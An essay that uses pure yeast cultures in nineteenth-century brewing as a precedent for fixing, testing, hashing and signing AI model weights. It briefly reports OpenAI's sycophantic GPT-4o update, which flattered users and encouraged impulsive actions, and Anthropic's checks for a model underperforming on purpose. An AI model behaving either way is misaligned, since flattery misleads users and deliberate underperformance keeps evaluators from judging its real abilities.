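# Pure yeast cultures as a precedent for fixing, storing and verifying AI model weights

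## What brewers and AI developers each need to keep constant

A pure yeast culture is a population of yeast grown from a single cell, with no other organism present. Breweries began using pure cultures in 1883, when the microbiologist Emil Christian Hansen introduced one at the Carlsberg brewery in Copenhagen. Until then, nearly all brewers had fermented their beer with a mixture of yeasts saved from the previous batch, and the beer varied with the mixture. A pure culture gave the brewer one chosen yeast, which a laboratory could check for contamination and regrow from a stored stock.

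AI developers have a task that looks similar. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer tests one version before release, and customers then build products on that version. The developer has to keep an exact copy and be able to show that the copy now answering customers is the one that passed the tests. How far the brewers' practice can guide this work depends on what each group needs to keep constant and what causes it to change.

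### How a brewery starts a fermentation

Beer starts as wort, the sugary liquid that a brewer draws from malt. Malt is sprouted, dried grain, usually barley. *The lost world of farmhouse brewing*, an article from the Belgian life-science institute VIB, explains that enzymes in the malt turn starch into sugar in hot water. Most brewers boil the wort with hops and cool it. They then add yeast, a single-celled fungus that consumes the sugar and produces alcohol, carbon dioxide and a range of flavour compounds. Brewers call this step pitching, and the yeast they add is the pitching yeast.

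In *Studies on Fermentation* (1876), the French chemist Louis Pasteur gave the usual dose of yeast as 100 to 200 grams, pressed, per hundred litres of wort. In the warm fermentations that most of Europe then used or had recently given up, the crop of new yeast reportedly weighed five to seven times what the brewer had put in. Breweries therefore grew more yeast than they needed and put part of the crop into the next batch, a practice called repitching. When a brewery's yeast went bad, it asked another brewery for a fresh supply, and the other brewery usually agreed because it might need the same favour later. Pasteur wrote that "a brewer never prepares his own yeast" and traced the chain of loans back to a first brewery that nobody could name.

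Repitching differs from spontaneous fermentation, in which the brewer adds no yeast. The best-known example is lambic, a sour beer from the country around Brussels. *The Microbial Diversity of Traditional Spontaneously Fermented Lambic Beer* describes how the brewer leaves the cooked wort overnight in a shallow open vessel, moves it to wooden casks in the morning and lets the microbes that have settled in it ferment it for one to three years. The casks also contribute microbes, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Non-Conventional Yeasts*. Few brewers took the risk because, as Pasteur explained, wort left alone usually goes sour or putrid, whereas grape juice is acid enough to turn into wine.

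Lengeler, Stovicek and colleagues (2020) write in *Never Change a Brewing Yeast?* that after 1883 pure cultures replaced both spontaneous fermentations and those repitched with yeast from an earlier batch. Pasteur, writing closer to the time, said that brewers never left wort to ferment by itself. Lambic brewers did, but pure cultures mainly replaced repitched mixed yeast. Brewers still repitch, as Walther, Hesselbart and Wendland (2014) note in *Genome Sequence of Saccharomyces carlsbergensis, the World's First Pure Culture Lager Yeast*, but the cells now come from an isolated strain.

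### What Pasteur showed

In 1866 a serious outbreak of souring hit the stock beer at Burton-on-Trent, then Britain's leading brewing town. Horace Brown, who was in his first year as a junior brewer there, recalled it in *Reminiscences of Fifty Years' Experience of the Application of Scientific Method* (1916). The men in charge blamed the water, and some blamed obscure electrical influences. A popular manual of the time attributed all bad beer to atmospheric electricity and earth currents, and recommended insulating the vessels. Brown tested electric currents on a small scale and found no such effect.

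Chemists had no better explanation. The highly influential Justus von Liebig held that yeast acted as an unstable substance whose molecular motion spread to the sugar and broke it up. In 1856, a distiller in Lille asked Pasteur for help with disappointing batches of beetroot alcohol. Under the microscope, Pasteur saw that the cells' appearance changed with the yield. He then examined souring milk and found much smaller organisms. A trace of them soured a fresh sugar solution, and a drop of that solution soured the next. To answer the objection that decaying protein was the real cause, he grew both kinds of organism in liquids whose only nitrogen came from ammonium salts. By 1860, he had concluded that alcoholic fermentation accompanies the life of the yeast cell and does not result from its death or decay.

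It was still unclear where the organisms came from. At the end of 1858, the naturalist Félix Pouchet had argued that microbes could arise anew in a liquid that contained none. This idea, called spontaneous generation, is different from the spontaneous fermentation of lambic, in which living microbes fall in from the air. Pasteur put wort in a flask, drew the neck out into a long bent tube and boiled the liquid. Air could still pass in and out, but dust stuck to the walls of the tube. Liquids in such flasks stayed clear for the ten or twelve years that people had watched them. Hansen recounts in *Emil Chr. Hansen 5 Særtryk 1901-1909* (1909) that where other experimenters had seen life appear, Pasteur found a flaw in the procedure, such as unclean air or too little heat. When Nielsen (2025) writes in *The Power of Yeast* that Pasteur showed fermentation is not a spontaneous process, he means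 that it needs a living cell from outside, which is also true of lambic.

This dispute mattered to brewers because they could keep a yeast pure only if microbes did not form in clean wort. Microbes arrive on dust, tools and malt, or in the pitching yeast itself, so a brewer can in principle keep them out.

Pasteur also tied particular faults to particular organisms, first in a book on wine in 1866 and then in beer. In October 1871 he heated some bottles of beer to about 55 °C and left others from the same lot unheated. The following July the heated beer was sound, but the unheated beer was undrinkable and held five times as much volatile acid. Sediment from beer spoiled this way is full of threadlike organisms, which he found in the heated bottles only after a long search. At a large London brewery in September 1871, he had seen similar threads in the yeast and told the head brewer that the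 ales would not keep. The managers eventually admitted to having a store of beer that had gone bad about a fortnight after brewing, and they had bought a microscope by the time Pasteur returned some eight days later.

The proof was stronger for some faults than for others. Brown points out that for vinegar, Pasteur could add a pure culture to a sterile liquid and reproduce the fault at will, while for "turned" wine he had only found the organism and the fault together. Some wine faults involve no microbe at all, such as the darkening that iron salts can cause.

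Brewers still had a problem after getting rid of bacteria, because the yeast itself was a mixture of several yeasts. In December 1872 Pasteur dried a commercial Dutch yeast with plaster. He revived it in clean wort the next July, and under the microscope it looked uniform. By November the cells looked old and mostly dead, and when he moved some to fresh wort, a different yeast grew, with jointed cells. He concluded that this yeast had been there from the start, too rare to see, and had outlived the more common one.

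Purifying a yeast risked replacing it with another. At the Tourtel brewery in eastern France in 1875, Pasteur purified a yeast and considered the result beyond reproach. Its beer withstood summer rail journeys of more than 300 miles, then two months in a cellar where the brewery's ordinary beer spoiled within three weeks. But it had an unpleasant yeasty taste and cleared badly. Pasteur guessed that another yeast in the original mixture had displaced the main one during purification.

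A brewer who wants the same beer every time needs yeast that is both clean and of the right strain, meaning a line that descends from one ancestor and differs from others of its species in stable traits. According to *Chemical Genetics*, a review of yeast in drug research, Carlsberg founded its laboratory in 1875 to make beer more consistent. Hansen took up the question there after Pasteur had stopped working on it. He had often seen pitching yeast spoil beer even when it contained no bacteria, and he traced the trouble to wild yeast, which is any yeast the brewer did not intend to have in the brewery. Even the "proper" beer yeast turned out to be several species and races, and Hansen found that each gave the beer a different character.

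### What stands behind one answer from a model

Suppose a customer asks in an online pharmacy's chat window whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. The pharmacy uses a model that runs on an AI developer's computers. The pharmacy's software sends the developer the question and the model's name, then shows the customer the reply.

A model's weights are the closest counterpart to the brewer's yeast. They are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. To answer a customer's question, the computer converts it into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one fragment, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process does not change the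 weights.

Training sets the model's weights through many small adjustments, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints from the same training run can answer the ibuprofen question differently, so a developer who reports a test result has to say which checkpoint produced it. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as answers approved by pharmacists. It starts from one checkpoint and produces different weights, even if the product keeps its name.

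Quantisation changes the weights without any training. It stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take up about 35. Four bits can express only sixteen values, so the software has to round. If the available values lie 0.1 apart, weights of 0.3172 and 0.2841 both become 0.3. Many answers stay the same. But if two candidates for the next fragment of text had almost the same probability, say "safe" and "risky", rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer builds on whichever word is chosen.

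The weights are only part of what shapes the reply. The pharmacy has probably put a system prompt before the question, with standing instructions such as recommending a pharmacist whenever two medicines might interact. A filter may block the question or the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also has an "effort" setting, which is high unless the customer's software changes it. All of this, together with the weights, the software and the hardware, makes up the serving configuration, which includes some of the safety measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. Only the safeguards in training change the weights.

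The answer *y* is a random draw from a distribution *P*(*y* | *x*, *θ*, *c*), where *x* is the customer's question, *θ* the weights and *c* the rest of the serving configuration. Changing *c* may change the answers even if the weights file stays the same. Fixing both *θ* and *c* keeps the distribution the same for a given question, though two customers who ask it may get different wording.

Some developers promise to keep more than the weights file constant. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or the configuration behind an existing model ID. A model ID is the full name of one snapshot, a version meant not to change. From the 4.6 generation of Claude models on, even a name without a date is a model ID. Some earlier models also have a shorter alias, which moves to the newest dated snapshot when one comes out, so a pharmacy that wants one of those models to stay fixed has to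 request it by its dated name. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* adds that snapshots with the same date are identical on every cloud platform. The promise about configuration does not cover all of *c*, because the pharmacy writes its own system prompt and can change it at any time.

### The argument from precedent

No published work appears to set brewers' pure cultures beside the weights of AI models, so the comparison has to stand as an argument by analogy. It has five premises:

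1. Brewers isolated one strain, and their beer became more consistent.
2. They identified that strain by stable traits, and so could tell whether they still had it.
3. They tested for contaminants, for example with the forcing test, which keeps a beer sample warm so that hidden microbes show themselves early.
4. They restarted from a stored stock when the working yeast had changed or picked up intruders.
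5. AI developers face the same kind of problem: something they cannot judge by looking at it has to behave the same way, under the same name, for a long time.

So the same steps should give developers the same control. The following sections test these premises, in brewing and in AI.

The historical premises are that brewers took each step and that each step had the effect attributed to it. The second is harder to establish. VIB credits Hansen's method with making fermentation much more reproducible, but efficient refrigeration machines also spread through lager breweries from the 1870s, according to *The Transformation of Brewing* (Anderson, 2005). Pasteur had already observed that spoilage organisms rarely appear below 10 °C, so some of the consistency that brewers gained in those years must have come from refrigeration.

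The premise about AI developers matters more. A brewer in the 1870s did not know what was in the yeast and had to isolate strains to find out. A developer already has the weights in a file and can copy them exactly. If the uncertainty is instead in the serving configuration or in behaviour that tests have not yet revealed, a developer could follow all of the brewers' steps and still not know what the pharmacy's customer will read.

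## Isolating one strain and choosing one model

### Why clean yeast was not enough

In the early 1880s, some of the large Copenhagen breweries were losing beer that turned cloudy or developed a bitter taste and a bad smell. The cause was wild yeast in the pitching yeast, though brewers usually blamed bacteria, the water, the malt or their brewing methods. Jorgensen, who ran a fermentation laboratory in Copenhagen, reports in *Micro-organisms and Fermentation* (1893) that Hansen traced the taste and smell to one species and the cloudiness to two others.

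Crane's *Legends of brewing* quotes Hansen on how an outbreak began. Workers spilled spent yeast in the yard and carried it down to the cellars on their boots, or it dried to dust and blew into the open coolers. At first there was too little wild yeast to notice, but repitching carried it from batch to batch, and it could build up until all the beer in the brewery went bad.

Pasteur's remedy could make this worse. He grew impure yeast in a sugar solution with a little tartaric acid to hold back bacteria. Hansen found that wild yeasts thrive in that solution and sometimes replace the brewing yeast altogether. Jorgensen considered all such treatments a gamble, because a brewer who does not know what is in a mixture cannot know which part the treatment will favour.

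Two good yeasts could also cause trouble when mixed. Hansen found that Carlsberg bottom yeasts No. 1 and No. 2 (lager yeasts that settle at the bottom of the vessel) each made faultless beer alone, but adding a little of either to the other made the beer more likely to turn cloudy.

Jorgensen classes No. 2 as a cultivated yeast and shows that other breweries chose to use it, which makes his account more convincing than Crane's description of No. 2 as a wild intruder that caused the bad taste at Carlsberg. In 1885 the director of Munich's brewing station reported that breweries using a Carlsberg yeast, which Jorgensen identifies as No. 2, were pleased with how well their beer kept.

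### How Hansen grew a culture from one cell

To separate the races in a brewery's yeast, Hansen first needed a reliable way to grow a culture from a single cell.

Joseph Lister had tried something similar in 1878 with the bacteria that sour milk. He counted the bacteria in a very small drop and worked out how much sterile water to add so that each drop would contain fewer than one on average. He then put a drop into each of five glasses of boiled milk, and one glass curdled. That glass had probably received a single bacterium, but Lister could not confirm this.

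Hansen developed the method for yeast in 1881. He diluted some yeast with sterile water, shook it hard and counted the cells in a small drop under the microscope, using a glass engraved with squares. In Jorgensen's example, the drop holds ten cells. Hansen then shook the liquid again and moved another drop of the same size into 20 cubic centimetres of sterile water. After more shaking, he put one cubic centimetre into each of 20 flasks of nutrient liquid, so the flasks shared about ten cells.

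Jorgensen writes that half of the flasks have then probably received one cell each. That would happen only if no two cells landed in the same flask. If the cells spread independently, with an average of *λ* per flask, the chance that a flask receives exactly *k* cells follows the Poisson distribution:

*P*(*k*) = *λ*^*k* · *e*^(−*λ*) / *k*!

A flask with no cells stays clear. Among the flasks that grow, the share that began from one cell is therefore

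*P*(1) / (1 − *P*(0)) = *λ* / (*e*^*λ* − 1)

| Average cells per flask | No cell | One cell | Two or more | Growing flasks that began from one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |

Jorgensen's example uses 20 flasks with an average of half a cell each. About twelve would stay clear, six would receive one cell and two would receive more. Crane describes a version with an average of one cell per portion, where only 58% of the growing cultures would be pure. Diluting to an average of a tenth of a cell raises this to 95%, but leaves nine flasks in ten without yeast.

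Hansen found a way to avoid most of that waste. He shook the freshly filled flasks and left them standing. The cells sank and usually settled apart, and after some days each had grown into a white speck on the glass. He kept the flasks with only one speck.

This check can fail if two cells settle side by side or stick together. Jorgensen notes elsewhere that yeast cells often form clusters which shaking does not always break up, and these clusters also make the Poisson figures too optimistic. Even if one in twenty of the flasks with several cells showed only a single speck, more than 98% of the cultures Hansen kept at half a cell per flask would still have come from one cell. Checking the specks would have improved purity more than diluting five times further.

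The bacteriologist Robert Koch used another method. He mixed microbes into warm gelatine and let it set on a glass plate, so that each could grow into a separate colony. Hansen tried this in 1883 with two yeasts that he could tell apart under the microscope, and one of the colonies contained both. In 1891 a researcher named Holm ran 23 series of experiments and found that 100 colonies had come from 108 cells on average, so up to eight in a hundred could have been mixed. In his own version, Hansen spread the cells thinly in gelatine under a cover glass, found single ones with the microscope and marked where they lay, so he knew which colonies had grown from one cell.

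Even a colony from one cell can become mixed as it grows. Transgene's *Portraits of blue-skies research at Carlsberg Laboratory* describes lager yeasts as prone to losing chromosomes. If one cell loses a chromosome, its descendants can form a visibly different section of the colony. Claes Gausmann, a yeast geneticist at Carlsberg, separates such sections with a fine platinum needle.

### From one flask to 173 breweries

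After isolating a set of pure yeasts, Hansen had to find out which one to brew with. According to Craft Beer & Brewing, he ran a long series of trial fermentations, comparing the yeasts' performance and the quality of the beer. He chose No. 1, which Snorrason, in *Hansen, Emil Christian*, identifies as the old Carlsberg brewery's common yeast, obtained in Munich in 1845 by the owner, J. C. Jacobsen. Hansen had therefore recovered a yeast the brewery had used for almost forty years, free of the wild yeasts that had contaminated it.

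Jacobsen was sceptical at first because, like many brewers, he thought lager needed several yeasts. He believed the yeast that carried out the main fermentation could not also complete the slow after-fermentation in storage. According to Carlsberg's booklet *Prof. Dr. Emil Chr. Hansens Rendyrkningssystem* (1908), he changed his mind when he saw the results in his own brewery. Old Carlsberg first pitched a production brew with pure yeast on 12 November 1883, and both stages of fermentation went normally. Crane writes that by 1884 the brewery's whole output, 200,000 hectolitres, depended on pure yeast.

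A laboratory flask yields too little yeast for that, so Hansen and the brewery director, Captain Kühle, designed a propagation apparatus. Carlsberg dates it to two years after the first brew, while a Prague professor whom Jorgensen quotes gives 1887. The apparatus had two closed cylinders and a supply of filtered air. Boiling wort ran from the brewery's copper into the first cylinder, where the operator aerated it and cooled it with water. The operator then forced the wort into the second cylinder and added the pure yeast through a small side tube. Once the yeast had multiplied and settled, a stirrer lifted it off the bottom so it could flow out through a tap.

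This gave enough yeast to pitch about eight hectolitres. If each brew produced five times the yeast it used, the low end of Pasteur's figures for warm fermentations, three successive brews would yield enough for 1,000 hectolitres. The apparatus could run for years from one starting culture.

Carlsberg patented neither the method nor the apparatus. Jacobsen wanted the whole industry to benefit from the laboratory's discoveries, and the laboratory's rules forbade keeping any important result secret. He also gave the yeast to other brewers. Hansen made no money from the invention until the Carlsberg Foundation gave him an honorary award in 1893.

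Anderson reports that within ten years, 173 breweries in 23 countries had installed Hansen's propagation plants. This excludes breweries that bought pure yeast from a laboratory. Jorgensen supplied about 65 of them, an experimental station in Nuremberg about 100 and an institute in the United States more than 60. Few British brewers adopted pure yeast. Hansen thought the outbreaks in Copenhagen had sped up adoption, because he could show what pure yeast could do when brewers were already losing beer.

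Adoption on this scale suggests that brewers found the method useful, but it doesn't show how much more consistent their beer became. Much of the praise also came from people with a stake in the method. Jorgensen sold pure yeast and had helped design a competing apparatus, and Carlsberg published its booklet to celebrate its achievement.

The Munich report of 1885 is more informative because it includes complaints. Most breweries that tried the Carlsberg yeast found it left too much sugar unfermented, and some disliked the taste. Yet every report that reached the director praised the beer's clarity and how well it kept. Pure yeast seems to have made beer more stable even for brewers who would have preferred a different strain. Those brewers still needed trial fermentations to find a strain that suited them.

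Hansen's experiment with No. 1 and No. 2 is the best evidence that isolation itself mattered, because he compared each yeast alone with the same yeast plus a small admixture. Together with the Munich report, it supports the first premise of the argument from precedent, that isolating one strain made beer more consistent. It is harder to say how much of the overall improvement came from the yeast, because refrigeration was spreading and some breweries were replacing open coolers with closed ones at the same time.

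### How developers choose a checkpoint

A developer can go straight to the trials, without the flasks Hansen used to isolate a strain, because the training software saves each checkpoint as a separate file. A copy of that file contains nothing from the checkpoints before or after it.

*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes such a trial for a model that shortens what a coding assistant has to read. The team saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps and compared the last five on 100 examples unlike the training data. All five scored within three percentage points of each other on deciding what to leave out. A score near 50% on 100 examples has a standard error of about five points, so a gap that small is weak evidence that one checkpoint is better, even though the team tested all five on the same examples.

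The final checkpoint, from step 2,538, came closest to the reference texts. The team released step 2,000 instead, because it was the only checkpoint that passed all four tests on real workloads. The final checkpoint also shortened text more at a setting that should have shortened it less, a fault that appeared in one diagnostic test but not in the main comparison. The team concedes that the choice "is not fully determined by the numbers we can publish" and that a reader who repeated the published comparison would pick step 2,200.

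Jacobsen also based his decision on a trial under working conditions. For *Paritok-4B*, a later reader could not learn from the published scores alone why the team chose that file, so a record of the choice has to include the reasons.

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) give a fuller record for a Tamil chat model in *Agaram 2.5B*. For each checkpoint they name, they state which weights it started from and what they used it for. They used one for a four-day public preview in October 2026, and it often failed its users. A model from another run chatted better but was worse at translating from English into Tamil, so they did not release it. They then rebuilt the fine-tuning data and released the checkpoint from step 700 of a new run, although that run continued to step 1,029.

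Kumaresan and colleagues also kept their main test separate from model selection. This matters because a developer who compares many checkpoints will usually find one that does well on a given test partly by luck. The released model picked the expected tool on all 25 prompts in one set, but the team had used that set during selection, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would do on new prompts. For the main comparison, they chose the model before it had answered any of 100 sealed prompts written by people. An AI judge preferred its answers to those of the preview model by a net 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 14.5 to 45.

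Sometimes the trial does not produce a clear winner. *PAN 2* (2026) compares three versions of a model that simulates how a scene develops. Reviewers rated the released version highest, ahead of the other two by 17.7 and 28.3 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a 17.7-point lead means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. The 95% intervals for both leads included zero, so the comparison did not establish which version was best. The team could still release one and keep it fixed.

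Developers also run tests before training has finished. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card in which Anthropic describes its testing of that model. Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. The transcripts came from a mix of snapshots that included two partly trained ones and the final one. Early tests can reveal a problem in time to fix it. But a finding from the pooled transcripts does not describe the released snapshot alone, so testers have to record which snapshot produced each result.

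### Where a single file differs from a single strain

The released *PAN 2* model is a merge of two checkpoints. In the usual method of merging, the developer takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

*θ* = 0.7 *θ*₁ + 0.3 *θ*₂

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the two checkpoints, and 70% and 30% are the proportions the team used. If a weight is 0.20 in the first checkpoint and 0.30 in the second, it becomes 0.23 in the merged model.

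A merged model is closer to a hybrid yeast than to the kind of mixture Hansen wanted to get rid of. Walther and colleagues found that No. 1 itself descends from a cross between two yeast species. Each cell carries genetic material from both, so a culture grown from one cell is pure even though its ancestry is mixed. When a brewery pitches No. 1 and No. 2 together, one can outgrow the other and the proportions can change with every batch, whereas the proportions in a merged model are fixed and every exact copy has the same weights. A developer can therefore keep a model constant even if it descends from more than one earlier model.

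Combining changes that work well separately can still go wrong in AI, at the earlier stage of training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests small training changes separately, then combines them into one candidate model. Several changes in this update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem together, partly because a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

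This only partly resembles the trouble with No. 1 and No. 2. Hansen could solve his problem by growing the two yeasts separately, but OpenAI had already combined the changes in one set of weights, and no one can separate them by sorting the weights. The company had to go back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The same episode shows how a developer can choose the wrong model despite a trial. OpenAI had run its standard tests and given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement instead of a score.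 A brewer who judged a yeast only by how clear the beer was could similarly choose one that made the beer taste bad.

Brewers and developers also get their candidates in different ways. Hansen mostly chose among existing yeasts, although Jorgensen notes that Hansen produced some useful varieties by treating brewery yeasts more harshly. A developer makes every candidate and can make more if none is good enough, as Kumaresan and colleagues did after their preview. This gives the developer more control but also more chances to pick a model that happens to suit the tests. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until a checkpoint passes, the tests have helped shape the model, and passing them is weaker evidence of how it will treat the pharmacy's customers.

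Hansen had another advantage, because Carlsberg's brewers had decades of experience with No. 1 before he isolated it. The developer of a new checkpoint knows only how it behaved in tests, so a limited release, such as the four-day preview of the Tamil model, is more valuable than a trial brew was to Carlsberg. But a limited release provides evidence only about the checkpoint that people used. Kumaresan and colleagues had to test again because they released a different one.

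## What makes two yeasts or two models the same

A trial shows how one yeast or checkpoint performs. To rely on the result a year later, the brewer or developer has to know they still have the same one, and "the same" can mean at least four things.

### Name, lineage, behaviour and content

In the loosest sense, two things are the same if they have the same name. Hansen called one small-celled yeast *Saccharomyces exiguus*, a name he took from the botanist Reess. Jorgensen concedes that nobody can tell whether Reess's yeast was the same species, because any yeast of this genus can produce mostly small cells like these under certain conditions.

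Model names are also unreliable. Several accounts on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offer models called Llama. One account belongs to Meta, which develops Llama. Others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to show that users cannot rely on the name. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the Open Source Security Foundation's working group on AI, gives this example in the foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

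Two yeasts or two models share a lineage if one descends from the other or both descend from the same ancestor. A yeast strain is a lineage, and so are a checkpoint and the models fine-tuned from it. Members of a lineage can still behave differently. Hansen picked single cells from a pure culture of *S. ludwigii* and grew three varieties from them. One formed spores abundantly, another had almost lost the ability, and the third formed none.

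Two yeasts or two models behave the same if they respond alike under the same conditions. Drinkers and the pharmacy's customers care most about this, but it is hard to establish because nobody can test every condition.

Finally, two things can have exactly the same content. Copies of a file can match bit for bit, but living cultures never match exactly because their cells keep budding, ageing and dying. Two copies of a model with the same weights and serving configuration also behave the same, while models that share only a name or lineage may behave differently.

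### How Hansen told look-alike yeasts apart

Hansen could not read a yeast's content, and breweries rarely knew its lineage. He could only grow the yeast and observe what it did.

A microscope alone was not enough to tell yeast species apart. Hansen studied an English ale yeast and five wild species in detail. After a day in fresh wort at about 25 °C, three of the wild species consisted mostly of sausage-shaped cells, and the other three species mostly of round or oval ones. When he mixed species from the two groups, he could not tell which species a particular round cell belonged to. The same species could also look quite different when he changed the conditions.

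Hansen therefore looked for differences in how the yeasts developed. Yeast cells can form spores inside themselves on a moist surface with plenty of air. He prepared each yeast in the same way, spread the young cells on a damp gypsum block and kept the block at a set temperature. He then recorded when the first signs of spores appeared, because nobody could say exactly when a spore was ripe.

| Yeast | First signs of spores in the warm | First signs of spores in the cold |
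|---|---|---|
| *S. cerevisiae* I, an English ale yeast | 23 hours (25 °C) | 10 days (11.5 °C) |
| *S. pastorianus* I, makes beer bitter | 26 hours (23.5 °C) | 89 hours (10 °C) |
| *S. pastorianus* II, apparently harmless | 25 hours (25 °C) | 77 hours (11.5 °C) |
| *S. pastorianus* III, makes beer cloudy | 28 hours (25 °C) | 7 days (10.5 °C) |
| *S. ellipsoideus* I, found on grapes | 21 hours (25 °C) | 4½ days (10.5 °C) |
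| *S. ellipsoideus* II, makes beer cloudy | 27 hours (25 °C) | 5½ days (11 °C) |

All six species began within seven hours of each other in the warm, but in the cold they took from just over three days to ten. The small differences in temperature do not explain this spread, since *S. pastorianus* II took seven days only when Hansen cooled it to 7 °C, whereas *S. pastorianus* III took that long at 10.5 °C.

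The difference between *S. pastorianus* II and *S. pastorianus* III mattered to brewers, because one clouds beer and the other seems to do no harm. Hansen could not reliably distinguish them by cell shape in ordinary cultures, but he could in films, the skins of yeast that form on still wort after the main fermentation. In films grown at 13 to 15 °C, *S. pastorianus* II had mostly round and oval cells, while *S. pastorianus* III formed colonies of long, threadlike ones. In warmer films, the difference largely disappeared. On gelatine at 15 °C, the two were distinguishable by eye after sixteen days, because one had smooth edges and the other hairy ones.

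Hansen also tested which sugars each yeast could ferment. All six species and every lager yeast then in use fermented cane sugar, maltose and dextrose but not lactose, so the test could not tell them apart. It did rule out other yeasts. *S. exiguus* and *S. Ludwigii* cannot ferment maltose, the main sugar in wort. In wort, *S. Ludwigii* produced only 1.2% alcohol even after a long time, while the six species reached 4 to 6% in two weeks. Hansen also found that even large amounts of *S. exiguus* caused no fault in beer, though brewers had suspected it of spoiling beer.

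Hansen used the timing of spore formation to tell yeast species apart because it differed reliably between them, though drinkers never notice it. Other traits affected the beer. The chemist Borgmann fermented wort from a single brew with Carlsberg No. 1 in one vessel and No. 2 in another, and No. 2 produced about two-thirds more free acid.

All these traits were constant only under set conditions. When Hansen left the young cells in warm wort for two days instead of one, they formed fewer spores and formed them later. The yeast returned to normal once he went back to the standard preparation, so a laboratory that prepared its samples differently could have mistaken it for another species. A difference under identical treatment gave Hansen good reason to separate two yeasts, but a match was weaker evidence because another test might still show a difference.

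In the late twentieth century, laboratories adopted DNA typing, which compares the yeasts' genetic material, so the result no longer depends on growing conditions. It gives much better evidence of lineage, but two cultures with the same DNA pattern can still differ in parts of the genome that the test did not cover.

### How developers identify a model by its content

A developer can check a file's content directly by calculating a hash, a short value that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, whether the file holds one sentence or 140 gigabytes of weights. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Producing such a pair on purpose by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

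A developer who records a checkpoint's hash when testing it can recalculate the hash years later to check whether the file has changed. Unlike Hansen, the developer does not need to reproduce any special conditions.

However, a model usually consists of several files. Besides the weights, it needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments and gives each a number, and configuration files, which describe, among other things, how the layers fit together. Suppose a model was trained with a tokenizer that gives "aspirin" the number 8,214, and someone replaces it with a tokenizer that gives that number to "ibuprofen". A pharmacy customer who asks about ibuprofen then gets an answer about aspirin, although the weights haven't changed.

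Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if developers sign each of a model's files separately, users can combine genuine files that do not belong together. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a single signature for the whole collection of files.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format works this way. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how the signing software makes a manifest, a list of all the model's files with the hash of each. For files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, stored under the paths *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the manifest is

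*M* = {(*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (*p*ₙ, *H*(*f*ₙ))}

where *H* is the hash function. The software then uses the developer's private key to calculate a signature from *M*. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays as it was.

To check a downloaded model, a user first verifies the signature with the developer's public key, which shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact manifest. The user's software then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. CoSAI counts the model as valid only if every component matches. The software can hash many files at once to save time. A user who needs only some of the files, for instance because a website offers the weights in two formats, can check just those.

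Red Hat demonstrates the check on one of IBM's Granite models. The user signs the model, verifies it successfully, then deletes one configuration file and runs the check again. The second check fails, even though the weights have not changed.

### What a public log adds

A signature can be trusted only while the private key is secure, because anyone who steals a company's key can sign their own models in its name. The format's developers therefore recommend Sigstore, a free signing service that does not require anyone to guard a key for years.

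Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign a model. The developer or the training software proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the certificate and the signature in a public log. The developer publishes proof of that entry with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

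Sigstore's developers intend the log to stop a rogue employee from releasing a model in the company's name. The log only makes such a release visible, so someone at the company has to watch for it. Google, which helped develop the format, adds that a public log prevents an attacker from showing different users different versions, so everyone gets the same model. That protection also depends on people comparing what they received with the log.

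Signing through Sigstore is optional. A developer can use an ordinary key or certificate instead, but then the signature file contains no log entry.

### Who signs models now

The chip company NVIDIA began using the format in March 2025, three months before it became a formal specification, and has since signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM also signs its Granite models. In *Granite trust, safety and security*, IBM tells users to verify models up to version 4.2 through Sigstore and those from 5.0 onwards with a conventional certificate. IBM still calls signing experimental and warns that future changes might break compatibility. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) also lists the AI company Cohere as an adopter.

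OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploading account's identity. A model uploaded by an impostor posing as Meta would then carry the identity of the impostor's account instead of Meta's.

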